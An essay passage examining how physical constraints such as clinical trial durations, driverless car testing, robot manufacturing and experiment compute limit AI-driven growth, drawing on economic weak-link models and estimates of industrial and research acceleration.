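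Clinical trials are the hardest part of the argument. Amodei attributes much of their slowness to drugs that barely work, because detecting small benefits takes large studies. Very effective drugs are approved faster. Regulators authorised the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines after nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. If trials of excellent drugs took about a year, AI could run many of them in parallel and make a few attempts at each problem within a decade.

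A great deal depends on trials taking only one year. If they take six, only drugs that enter trials in the first four years of a decade can reach patients by the end of it, and there is no time for a second attempt that builds on the first. One-year trials leave time for several attempts in a row.

### Does a better drug make for a faster trial?

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo argues that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Recruiting a thousand patients takes as long for a good drug as for a bad one. Even if a drug is certain to work, the trial has to show a benefit, and in chronic diseases the most important benefits, such as avoiding disability or death, take years to appear.

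Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, is Teslo's main example. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and results in these rats predict human results unusually well. Nearly 84% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58% for all diseases. Scannell and Bosley's reasoning implies that the field should be thriving, yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development. The trials need 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because fractures are rare even among people at high risk.

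A standard formula for trials of this kind shows what each side gets right. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect, researchers need to observe about

31 ÷ (ln h)²

fractures, where h is the fracture rate on the drug divided by the rate without it. A drug that prevents 30% of fractures (h = 0.7) needs about 250. If 10,000 people take part, half of them on the drug, and 1% of untreated people break a hip each year, the trial will record about 85 hip fractures a year and take nearly three years. A drug that prevents 70% needs only 22 fractures, which the same trial would record in four months.

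So Amodei is right that much stronger drugs allow much shorter trials, but Teslo is also right that being more confident in a drug doesn't shorten its trial. If AI made researchers almost certain that the weaker drug prevents 30% of fractures, regulators would still need to see about 250 fractures in the trial to confirm it. Neither a stronger drug nor greater confidence would speed up recruitment, and a four-month trial couldn't detect harm that appears after two years.

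Nearly everything favoured quick development of the COVID vaccines. They prevented most cases, and infections were so common that Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people recorded 170 cases in under four months. Governments also paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. A drug against ageing would take much longer to test because its effects take decades to appear. Amodei acknowledges this and hopes AI will produce cell and animal models, or simulations, that predict human results more accurately.

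That hope is for higher predictive validity, and Teslo doubts that AI can achieve it without more trials. Most models for drug development train on data from cells and animals, which represent human biology imperfectly. Better predictions require data from human trials, so slow trials also delay the AI that might make them less necessary. Small early trials matter most because researchers can run many of them quickly and learn from the failures.

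### Ways to shorten trials

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about, as bone density predicts fractures. Surrogates shorten trials, and they also affect which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study by the economists Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams, which compared blood cancers with solid tumours. The FDA relied on surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers also attracted 112% more private research investment. The two groups differ in other ways, so shorter trials may not explain the whole gap in investment.

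Relying on a bad surrogate can kill patients. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming that this would prevent deaths. A large trial then found that two of the drugs increased deaths. A surrogate therefore needs high predictive validity, as a laboratory test does, and proving its validity can be slow. Establishing bone density as a surrogate for fractures took 12 years, which Teslo attributes to scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process rather than to scientific difficulty. AI could help combine the data, but companies would have to share them first.

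Adaptive designs let researchers change a trial while it runs, according to rules they set in advance. They can drop a dose that isn't working, move straight from Phase II to Phase III, or stop early when a drug clearly works. Checking the results more often raises the risk of a false positive. Five checks at the usual 5% threshold produce one about 14% of the time, so statisticians require stronger evidence at each check.

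Platform trials test several drugs against one shared control group. Testing four drugs in separate trials with 100 patients per group takes 800 patients, whereas a platform trial needs 500. Britain's RECOVERY trial used this approach for COVID-19. It began in March 2020 and by June had shown that the cheap steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The trial recruited quickly because hospitals were full of suitable patients and the paperwork was simple, and its main outcome took only 28 days to measure.

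Regulators could also let trials start sooner. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator, while American companies also have to apply to the FDA. Teslo reports that Australian sites start about twice as fast, but the figure comes from informal interviews with people in the industry.

Faster recruitment may be the simplest improvement. AI can already search medical records for suitable patients and help choose hospitals, although Teslo expects only marginal gains without changes to the rules. For a trial like rentosertib's, enrolling patients twice as fast would bring the results forward by about a year, to late 2028. Even if all 320 patients had enrolled on the first day, the results would not have come until September 2027, unless researchers found an earlier sign that the drug was protecting patients' lungs.

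## Robots and driverless cars in use

Google began its driverless car project, now a company called Waymo owned by Google's parent Alphabet, in 2009. About 14 years passed before the cars were giving 10,000 paid rides a week, even though a driving program doesn't have to wait for a disease to progress and its owner can send a new version to every car overnight. In November 2026 the cars were giving more than half a million paid rides a week. Waymo's record is the best public evidence of how fast software spreads when it has to move people through real streets.

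### Why machines learn slowly from the physical world

A chess program can play millions of games against itself in a day, but a car on the road gains only an hour of driving experience per hour. The essay *When Bits Hit Atoms* points out that more GPUs don't speed up real time, and that nobody can reset the physical world after a failed attempt. If a robot drops a glass, someone has to sweep up before it tries again. Each attempt also wears the motors and gears, and a mistake can injure someone, so engineers can't let the machine learn by making every possible error.

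Rare events are the hardest to learn from. American drivers average close to 100 million miles between fatal crashes. If driverless cars were equally dangerous, the chance of them covering N million miles without a fatal crash would be e^(−N/100), which falls to 5% at 300 million miles. A company therefore needs about 300 million miles with no fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers.

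The time needed to drive 300 million miles depends on the size of the fleet. Waymo's cars in California each drive about 170 miles a day. At that rate, the 444 cars it had in early 2024 would have needed nearly 11 years, and the 4,488 it had in November 2026 would need about 13 months. But the software changes many times in 13 months, so the early miles would be driven by a different version from the later ones. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised this objection to Waymo's safety record in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

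### From 2009 to half a million rides a week

For the first decade, software was the main limit on driverless cars. For a test ride by Fortune (2019) in the suburbs of Phoenix, Waymo picked a sunny morning and a straight route on wide roads, and its regular passengers still rode with a safety driver. Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

California fully approved driverless taxi services in San Francisco in August 2023, but driverless taxis in the state carried passengers less than half a million miles a month until mid-2024, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. By September 2025, the monthly total had reached nearly five million miles.

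| Date | Paid rides a week | Yearly growth since the previous row | Most likely limit in that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 10,000 | | Software, then permission |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 4.6-fold | Permission, then vehicles |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 4-fold | Vehicles |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 2.1-fold | Vehicles and opening new cities |
| September 2026 | 500,000 to 640,000 | up to 1.6-fold | Safety on freeways, permission, perhaps demand |

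The ride counts up to March 2026 are Waymo's own, as reported by Human Progress (*Waymo has doubled its weekly robotaxi rides in less than a year*), Mathews (2024, *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership*) and InsideEVs (*Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). The limits are inferred from events at the time.

The September figure is a range because Waymo has given no precise national figure since March. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) estimated 4 million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week, by assuming 1.4 million a month in the San Francisco Bay Area alone. That looks too high, because state data compiled for *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show 1.53 million rides in September for all of California, including Los Angeles. San Francisco and Los Angeles have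 about 55% of Waymo's cars, so if cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total was about 640,000 a week. Cars in newer cities are probably less busy, so the true total was probably lower.

Growth has slowed, and Waymo is well short of the million rides a week that its *2025 year in review* (2025) set as a goal for the end of 2026. A lack of money doesn't explain the shortfall, since the company raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

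A shortage of cars probably limited driverless services until recently. Waymo's first recall covered 444 vehicles (Shepardson, 2024, *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error*), and the recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488. If both counts are close to the size of the fleet, it grew 2.3-fold a year. But in California, cars were no longer scarce by the summer of 2026. Hubbard found that Waymo drove 18% more miles there in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides. The share of miles with no passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Some of the empty cars may have been preparing for new areas, and others may have been waiting for customers.

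Waymo surveys each area in detail before opening it to service, which limits where its cars can go. Service in a new city usually starts with 50 or 60 square miles, while San Francisco's service area covers more than 330. The service areas in Herger's list total roughly 1,600 square miles, slightly more than the area of Rhode Island.

### Fewer injuries on city streets

Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers that covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same cities. Over the full distance, Waymo's cars were in about 180 such crashes, while human drivers would be expected to have just over 1,000. Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected for human drivers.

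The comparison counts every crash, whoever was at fault. Nearly half of the injury crashes were rear-end collisions. Waymo's cars had 15 crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 of the more serious crashes and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Waymo's own mistakes almost always came from too much caution, such as stopping on a freeway.

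People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raised the human rate to make it comparable with its own. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The human rate varies by city, from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so the overall percentage depends on where the cars drive most.

An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found fewer crashes. The institute, which American car insurers fund, counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police and found 68% fewer per mile in four cities. Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's main competitors because, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major operator that volunteers its driverless mileage.

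These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because human drivers would be expected to have only about three fatal crashes in 271 million miles. The results also don't establish whether the cars are safe on freeways, which the figures for human drivers exclude.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

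Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. By the following spring, its cars had driven into closed construction zones more than a dozen times. The company stopped freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles for a software update in June (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). It began gradually resuming freeway rides in late July.

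The update didn't solve the problem. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Another car tried to get round police vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo says none of the incidents caused a collision or an injury.

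Waymo issued two recalls that month, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, which Waymo had fixed with new software before it filed the notice. The other was for the closed lanes, and Waymo's only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways.

Both recalls are for software, which takes very little time to install, but finding out whether it works takes much longer. The second freeway pause came six months after the first. Cars were back on freeways for about half of that time, and they encountered new construction zones only as fast as road crews set them up. A simulator can produce thousands of closed lanes a minute, but engineers still need real roads to discover which arrangements of cones, trucks and signs it got wrong.

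Driverless cars also still rely on people. According to Hubbard's figures, Waymo's remote staff helped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, about once every 200 miles, or nearly once a day for a typical car. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. Unless the cars become more capable, a fleet ten times as large would need about ten times as much help.

### General-purpose robots

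A driverless car has to steer, brake and avoid touching anything, while a general-purpose robot has to touch things on purpose and control far more joints. A recent test at Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany used a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026).

The robot was Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik. It picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed. One AI model kept track of the whole task while another controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time. 宋子乔 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reports that the model needed only a few weeks of extra training and lost little of its performance on the real line. DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept and didn't disclose the number of attempts,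 the length of the trial or the speed of the line.

Those omissions matter a great deal. If 96% is the success rate for each bracket and a robot picks one a minute, it fails about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, and somebody has to correct each failure. To fail only once a shift, it would need a success rate of 99.8%. The trial also covered only one kind of job, so it can't show whether the same robot could fit a door seal or clear a jammed conveyor.

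The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours of running time. The forearm broke down most often, because it packs motors and moving wires into a small space that is hard to cool.

Production of humanoid robots is still small. The research firm Omdia estimated in January 2026 that manufacturers had shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, mostly from China. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 ordinary industrial robots installed in 2024. Shipments overstate how many humanoids do useful work, since many go to laboratories, schools and exhibitions, so they are a much weaker measure of use than Waymo's paid rides.

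### Getting more out of each hour

Real time can't be sped up, but robots can learn more from each hour of it, most simply by pooling data from many machines. The robotics company Generalist AI reported in November 2025 that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of real-world object handling, which would take one person working 2,000 hours a year 135 years to record. The company said it was adding 10,000 hours a week and found that performance improved predictably as the data grew, much as it does for language models.

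Simulation can add a great deal to this. When NVIDIA introduced its humanoid model GR00T N1 in March 2025, it said it had generated the equivalent of 6,500 hours of human demonstrations in 11 hours, nearly 600 times as fast as real time. Combining these simulated demonstrations with real data improved the robot's performance by 40% compared with real data alone. NVIDIA sells the chips that run such simulations, so it has an interest in the result, but the comparison is the right one because it measures what simulation adds to real data without treating an hour of each as equal. The hours differ because a simulated robot never overheats or strips a gear, and simulated objects slip and bend only in the ways a programmer specified.

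General-purpose models let a robot reuse what it learned on other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports gains for Gemini Robotics 2.5 over an earlier model in tests on more than 200 tasks. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

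Waymo's driverless cars show how sharing experience across a fleet helps on public roads. By June 2026 they had driven only 8.6 million miles in the Atlanta area, less than a tenth of their total in Phoenix, yet their injury-crash rate in Atlanta was 87% below the human rate. Each new Waymo starts with the whole fleet's experience, including the years in Phoenix, which a new human driver can't do. But the cars also share their mistakes. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other, because both misjudged how the pickup would move while a tow truck was pulling it backwards.

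### When skill is no longer the limit

Skill is improving faster than anything else about these machines. Even a robot that could do every factory task perfectly would have to be built, and on the battery described earlier it would run for about four hours before swapping packs.

Manufacturing takes time, but it isn't close to any hard limit. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. If each driverless car covered as much distance as Waymo's cars do now, driving a tenth of those miles would take about 5 million cars. That is roughly a third of the number Americans buy in a year, so the car industry could clearly produce them. Waymo's fleet would need more than eight years to reach that size if it kept growing 2.3-fold a year. Humanoid production has further to go, since it would have to rise 77-fold from its 2025 level to reach a million a year. That would take a little over six years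 if output doubled annually.

Reliability testing is harder to speed up. Suppose a factory wants robots that run for an average of 5,000 hours between breakdowns. By the same reasoning as for fatal crashes, the maker needs about 15,000 hours without a breakdown to be 95% confident of meeting that target. A hundred robots working round the clock could run those hours in just over six days. But each robot would have run for only 150 hours, so the test would miss a gear that wears out after 3,000. Under normal use, that fault would take at least 125 days to appear, however many robots the maker tested.

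## Economic models and forecasts of growth under bottlenecks

Economists use weak-link models, which treat every task as necessary, to estimate how much slow tasks hold back an economy. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

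### The weak-link formula

Suppose an economy has two tasks, with outputs Y₁ and Y₂. Total output Y then follows from

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a₁ × Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂ × Y₂^((σ−1)/σ)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If we measure every output relative to today's level, so that each starts at 1, the weights a₁ and a₂ are the two tasks' shares of income.

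At σ = 0.5 the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and the formula becomes

1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂

If the first task earns 30% of income, a tenfold rise in its output lowers 1/Y from 1 to 0.03 + 0.7 = 0.73, so total output rises 1.37-fold. If the task's output becomes unlimited, its term disappears and total output rises 1/0.7 = 1.43-fold. Amdahl's law gives the same figures when 30% of a process speeds up, because at σ = 0.5 the two formulas are identical.

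For any σ below one the exponent is negative, so the term for a free task always disappears. If tasks with a combined income share s become free and nothing else changes, total output rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

| Income share of the free tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.43 | 25 |
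| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 512 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 500 billion |

Free software would therefore add about 2% to output at σ = 0.5 and less than 1% at σ = 0.3. Making 30% of the economy free would add 43% to output at σ = 0.5 and multiply it by 25 at σ = 0.9. At σ = 1 or above, output has no ceiling. People who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree widely about growth if they assume different values of σ.

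The formula holds all other work fixed, so it leaves out an important possibility, that people replaced by AI could move to other jobs. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use it to estimate what would happen if AI did all cognitive work for free, which they take to be a third of the economy. At their preferred σ of 0.3, output rises by only about 19%. If the displaced workers all moved into the remaining human jobs, were equally good at them and so doubled the labour there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%, which is two and a half times as large but still modest for unlimited free cognitive work.

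### What is known about σ

Nobody has measured σ between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti start from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, most of which give values below one. A review of many studies argues for 0.3, and recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. These values should be higher than the σ between tasks, because firms can also respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks, so Jones and Tonetti choose a number at the low end.

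They also look at computers, which have become vastly more plentiful. If σ were above one, their share of income would have grown as they spread. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. Prices fell so fast that the economy now spends a smaller share of income on far more computing, as σ below one implies.

Economists still disagree about the elasticity of substitution, σ. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below one to above one. In another published article, summarised by Conversable Economist, the Stanford economist Jones calculates that automating half of all inputs would raise output by 19%, which the formula gives only if σ is about 0.2. At 0.5, the same automation would double output, so the difference between 0.2 and 0.5 matters even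 though both values are well below one.

Past data also come from an economy in which no large group of tasks was close to free. If AI made design and legal advice almost costless, firms would have strong reasons to redesign products to use more of both and less physical labour, which would raise σ over time. But σ could also stay low, because design cannot replace physical inputs such as the copper in an electrical transformer.

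### How Jones and Tonetti measured past automation

Jones and Tonetti studied how much of past growth came from automation. They used official figures on output, labour and capital for American private business from 1950 to 2023, with separate data for five industries. There are no official figures on which tasks machines have taken over, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For the car industry, for example, the tool listed 100 tasks that people could do in 1950, such as installing windscreens, and estimated how far factories had automated each one by later dates.

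By this measure, machines did 33% of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

To derive productivity from this, Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks used at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks people still did. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for humans are easy for machines, and vice versa. Human sight and balance improved over millions of years of evolution, which did nothing to improve long division. Tasks that take people a lot of effort should therefore be automated first.

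The calculation shows that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. A firm automates a task when a machine and a worker cost the same, so the switch yields no immediate gain. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened, even if machines had improved just as much. Those improvements would have raised productivity only in tasks where it was already high.

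These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. At σ = 0.5, the lost growth is 134% of the total. This would mean that productivity would have fallen since 1950, which is hard to believe. The estimate of automation's contribution to growth has also changed. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti reported that stopping automation would have eliminated essentially all the growth, and they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation.

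### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti model future growth as a feedback loop. Output funds research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks in both production and research. In the slow simulation, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have historically. In the fast simulation, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people.

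In the March 2026 version, growth in the slow simulation reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the fast simulation, it passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential task. The latest figures, from slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), are somewhat higher.

| Version | Slow simulation: income above trend in 2040 | Slow simulation: income above trend in 2060 | Fast simulation: growth in 2040 |
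|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4% | 19% | – |
| March 2026 | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
| May 2026 | 4% | 15% | 13% |

The conclusion about the slow simulation has survived each revision, at least for the next few decades. Its distant future is much less certain. Growth there depends on the strength of the feedback loop, which the paper calls Φ. If Φ is below one, growth eventually settles at

Φn/(1 − Φ)

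where n is population growth. If Φ is above one, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti calculate a Φ of 0.95 for the slow simulation, which with population growth of 1% gives 19% a year in the very long run. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%.

They calculate a Φ of 0.95 using a long-run capital share of 0.36. But with the σ of 0.3 and the other parameter they list, their formula gives a share of 0.41, which raises Φ to about 1.13, above the threshold for an explosion. A σ of 0.2 would give 0.36, so they may have mixed two versions of the model. Either way, the slow simulation is so close to the threshold that a small correction could change whether growth eventually explodes.

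The model's equations produce infinite income, which is impossible on a finite planet. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that friction and physical boundaries usually slow such growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. The weak links in the model are all tasks done by people. The model doesn't account for ore, land or waste heat, so it can't show where growth would start to slow.

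### Critics who expect faster growth

The blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It disputes the speed of automation more than the value of σ, which it argues will stop mattering once people are no longer the weak links. Jones and Tonetti infer from a century of data that some tasks will take a very long time to automate. Bayesian Investor replies that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 would hardly show it.

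The disagreement is specific enough to test. Jones and Tonetti expect people to be rewiring renovated buildings, running kindergartens and caring for confused elderly patients for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of those tasks growth requires, and says ordinary hardware engineering is the main limit on robot progress. That may be true, but hardware engineering involves wear tests and factories, which are hard to speed up. Bayesian Investor also expects weak links after 2030, mostly in energy rather than labour.

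Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks at once, whereas companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks, where a breakthrough is most valuable. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI cannot speed up its own improvement in particular. Coey also doubts that AI will leave the model's basic parameters unchanged. For example, if AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, each new idea might become easier to discover.

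These are good reasons to expect faster growth than in the slow simulation, but they don't establish how much faster. Directing research at a bottleneck helps most when the bottleneck is a lack of ideas. Researchers in the osteoporosis trials described earlier already had good candidate drugs but still had to wait years for fractures to occur.

Other modellers avoid the weak-link result by choosing σ = 1. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, does this for simplicity, though it describes bottlenecks as an important feature of the economics of AI. It also shows that automating new tasks fast enough can offset the drag from bottlenecks. When the feedback is only just strong enough for an explosion, though, the explosion might still take many decades to become noticeable.

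### Robots that build robots

If robots could do all physical work, human labour would no longer limit growth, which would depend instead on how quickly machines and factories could copy themselves. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar at Forethought called this the "industrial explosion" in 2025 and described three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots build robots and factories, doubling their number about once a year. Eventually, molecular-scale machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

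The values that Jones and Tonetti use for the American economy give a rough idea of the second stage. Machines, buildings and other capital are worth about 2.5 years of output, and 5% of them wear out each year. The growth rate of capital is therefore

(share of output reinvested ÷ 2.5) − 0.05

Reinvesting 20% of output, as we do now, gives growth of 3% a year. Reinvesting everything would give 35%, and capital would double in a little over two years. This assumes that robots replace all labour without needing extra capital of their own. To double every year, the economy would also have to get more output from each machine, by running factories day and night or concentrating on machines that pay for themselves quickly.

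Binder (2026), of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, does a more detailed version of this calculation in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The method, described in *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, uses official input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. A steel mill needs electricity, the power station needs turbines, and the turbine factory needs steel. Binder traces these purchases around the whole loop to calculate how long each industry takes to produce enough to replace its own capital and everything that went into it. This time limits how fast the industry can keep growing, and in Binder's calculations the limit is tightest for energy.

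*The AI industrial explosion part 3* cuts the central estimate of the doubling time to between four and eight months by allowing for cheaper, short-lived buildings and for production methods from any period since 1947. These are maximum rates for an economy devoted to growth. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal to grow that fast, so it would first have to take time to change what it produces.

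Long construction times matter more when growth is faster. Suppose a stock of machines would double every year if new ones could start work immediately. If each machine takes two years to build, the stock doubles only every two years, because the machines finished today were ordered when the economy was half as large. An economy that doubled every six months would be 16 times as large by the time a two-year construction project was finished. Today's data centers and chip factories take years to build, so doubling every few months would require very different buildings.

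Input-output tables also hide some physical inputs because they record broad categories of goods in dollars. An entry for semiconductors, for example, combines cheap chips with the most advanced ones, which only a few factories can make. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* suggested that doubling advanced chip production might be the main bottleneck. The tables also assume that an industry can double its output by doubling its purchases, which doesn't hold for a mine that has used up its best ore. Binder argued on Forethought's podcast that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier, presumably because rising prices encourage substitution. But finding and qualifying a substitute takes time, which the tables don't include.

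Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that robot production has been doubling about every three years. Most components could support much faster growth, but the supply of precision reducers, the compact gears in a robot's joints, currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. That limit is roughly 30 times current output, or about five doublings away, and Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise it as demand grows.

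Epoch AI's growth model, GATE, which Ege Erdil and colleagues published in 2025, has a different feedback loop. Investors buy computing power, which automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. How fast output doubles depends on how much computing it takes to automate the next task and what share of their income investors reinvest. GATE is therefore useful for studying how much companies should spend on chips, but less useful for studying physical delays. It treats all capital other than computing as one general stock, so it can't represent a project whose chips sit in a warehouse until an electrical transformer arrives.

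### Physical work that stays expensive to automate

Full automation may never happen if some physical tasks remain too expensive for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this possibility to economist Pascual Restrepo's model, in which AI can do any human task given enough computing power. In Restrepo's version, workers' share of income falls to zero as computing power grows without limit.

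Bara assumes that physical tasks require much more computing. If at least one essential task can never be automated, workers keep a share of income however cheap computing becomes. In one version of the model, that share equals the weight of physical work in production. This conclusion is sound but follows almost directly from the assumption. It also provides little information about the speed of growth, because this version sets σ = 1, which lets unlimited thinking raise output without limit even when people do all the physical work.

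In Bara's worked example, an hour of cognitive work takes 10¹⁴ operations and an hour of physical work takes 10²¹. Computing power starts at 10²² operations a year and grows by about 22% annually. On these assumptions, machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92.

Those dates are unusable because of a units error. The 10²² figure is an estimate of how many operations the world's AI chips can perform per second, not per year. In a year they could perform about 3 × 10²⁹, already far more than the cognitive work requires and about a third of what the physical work requires. With that correction, computing would be sufficient for the physical work in about six years rather than 92, even at 22% growth. However, Bara's workforce of about 500,000 people is too small for a real economy, which makes the estimated time too short.

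The corrected example suggests that Moravec's paradox is a weak argument for a very long delay if computing is the only cost. Robots also need durable hands, batteries, and data from the physical world, and none of these gets cheaper as fast as computing.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

Software seems to be the part of AI progress least exposed to physical delay. If AI systems could do AI research, each generation might help build a better one without waiting for new chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when this loop would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

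Better AI speeds up research, but each further improvement takes more work as the easy ones run out. AI progress becomes self-accelerating only if the speedup outweighs the extra work. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with an index compiled by Epoch AI, and calculate that for this to happen, a one-point rise in the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point since the launch of coding agents has been about 9%. They call the calculation rough, partly because it relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, and they think the effect has been growing recently. Self-sustaining acceleration could therefore begin soon, but their evidence suggests that it had not begun by September 2026.

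Experiments are the main physical bottleneck in AI research. Researchers usually can't tell whether an idea for training a model works until they train one with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. An AI that produced a thousand times as many ideas would still have to test them with the same supply of chips.

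In the weak-link table, the possible speedup depends heavily on σ, which measures how easily researchers and computing can substitute for each other. Suppose AI can do researchers' work for free, and that the cost of research was previously split equally between people and computing. Research would then run at most twice as fast if σ is 0.5, but could run up to 512 times as fast if σ is 0.9, and there would be no limit if σ is 1. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive, so we can't tell from existing evidence whether research would only double in speed or accelerate far more.

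How much a limited supply of chips slows AI research may depend on how large the experiments must be. If researchers can test ideas on small models, and better software reduces the compute needed to train those models, the same chips will support more experiments each year. But if an idea's value becomes clear only near the size of the largest models, each experiment will need more compute as those models grow. An AI with better judgement could also learn more from each run.

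Progress could also come in spurts. If AI can improve only one part of the training process, the other parts limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law), and progress would slow until researchers found a way to improve those too. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might become very good at optimising algorithms, where success is easy to check, without becoming much better at other valuable work. AI research could then accelerate with little effect on the wider economy.

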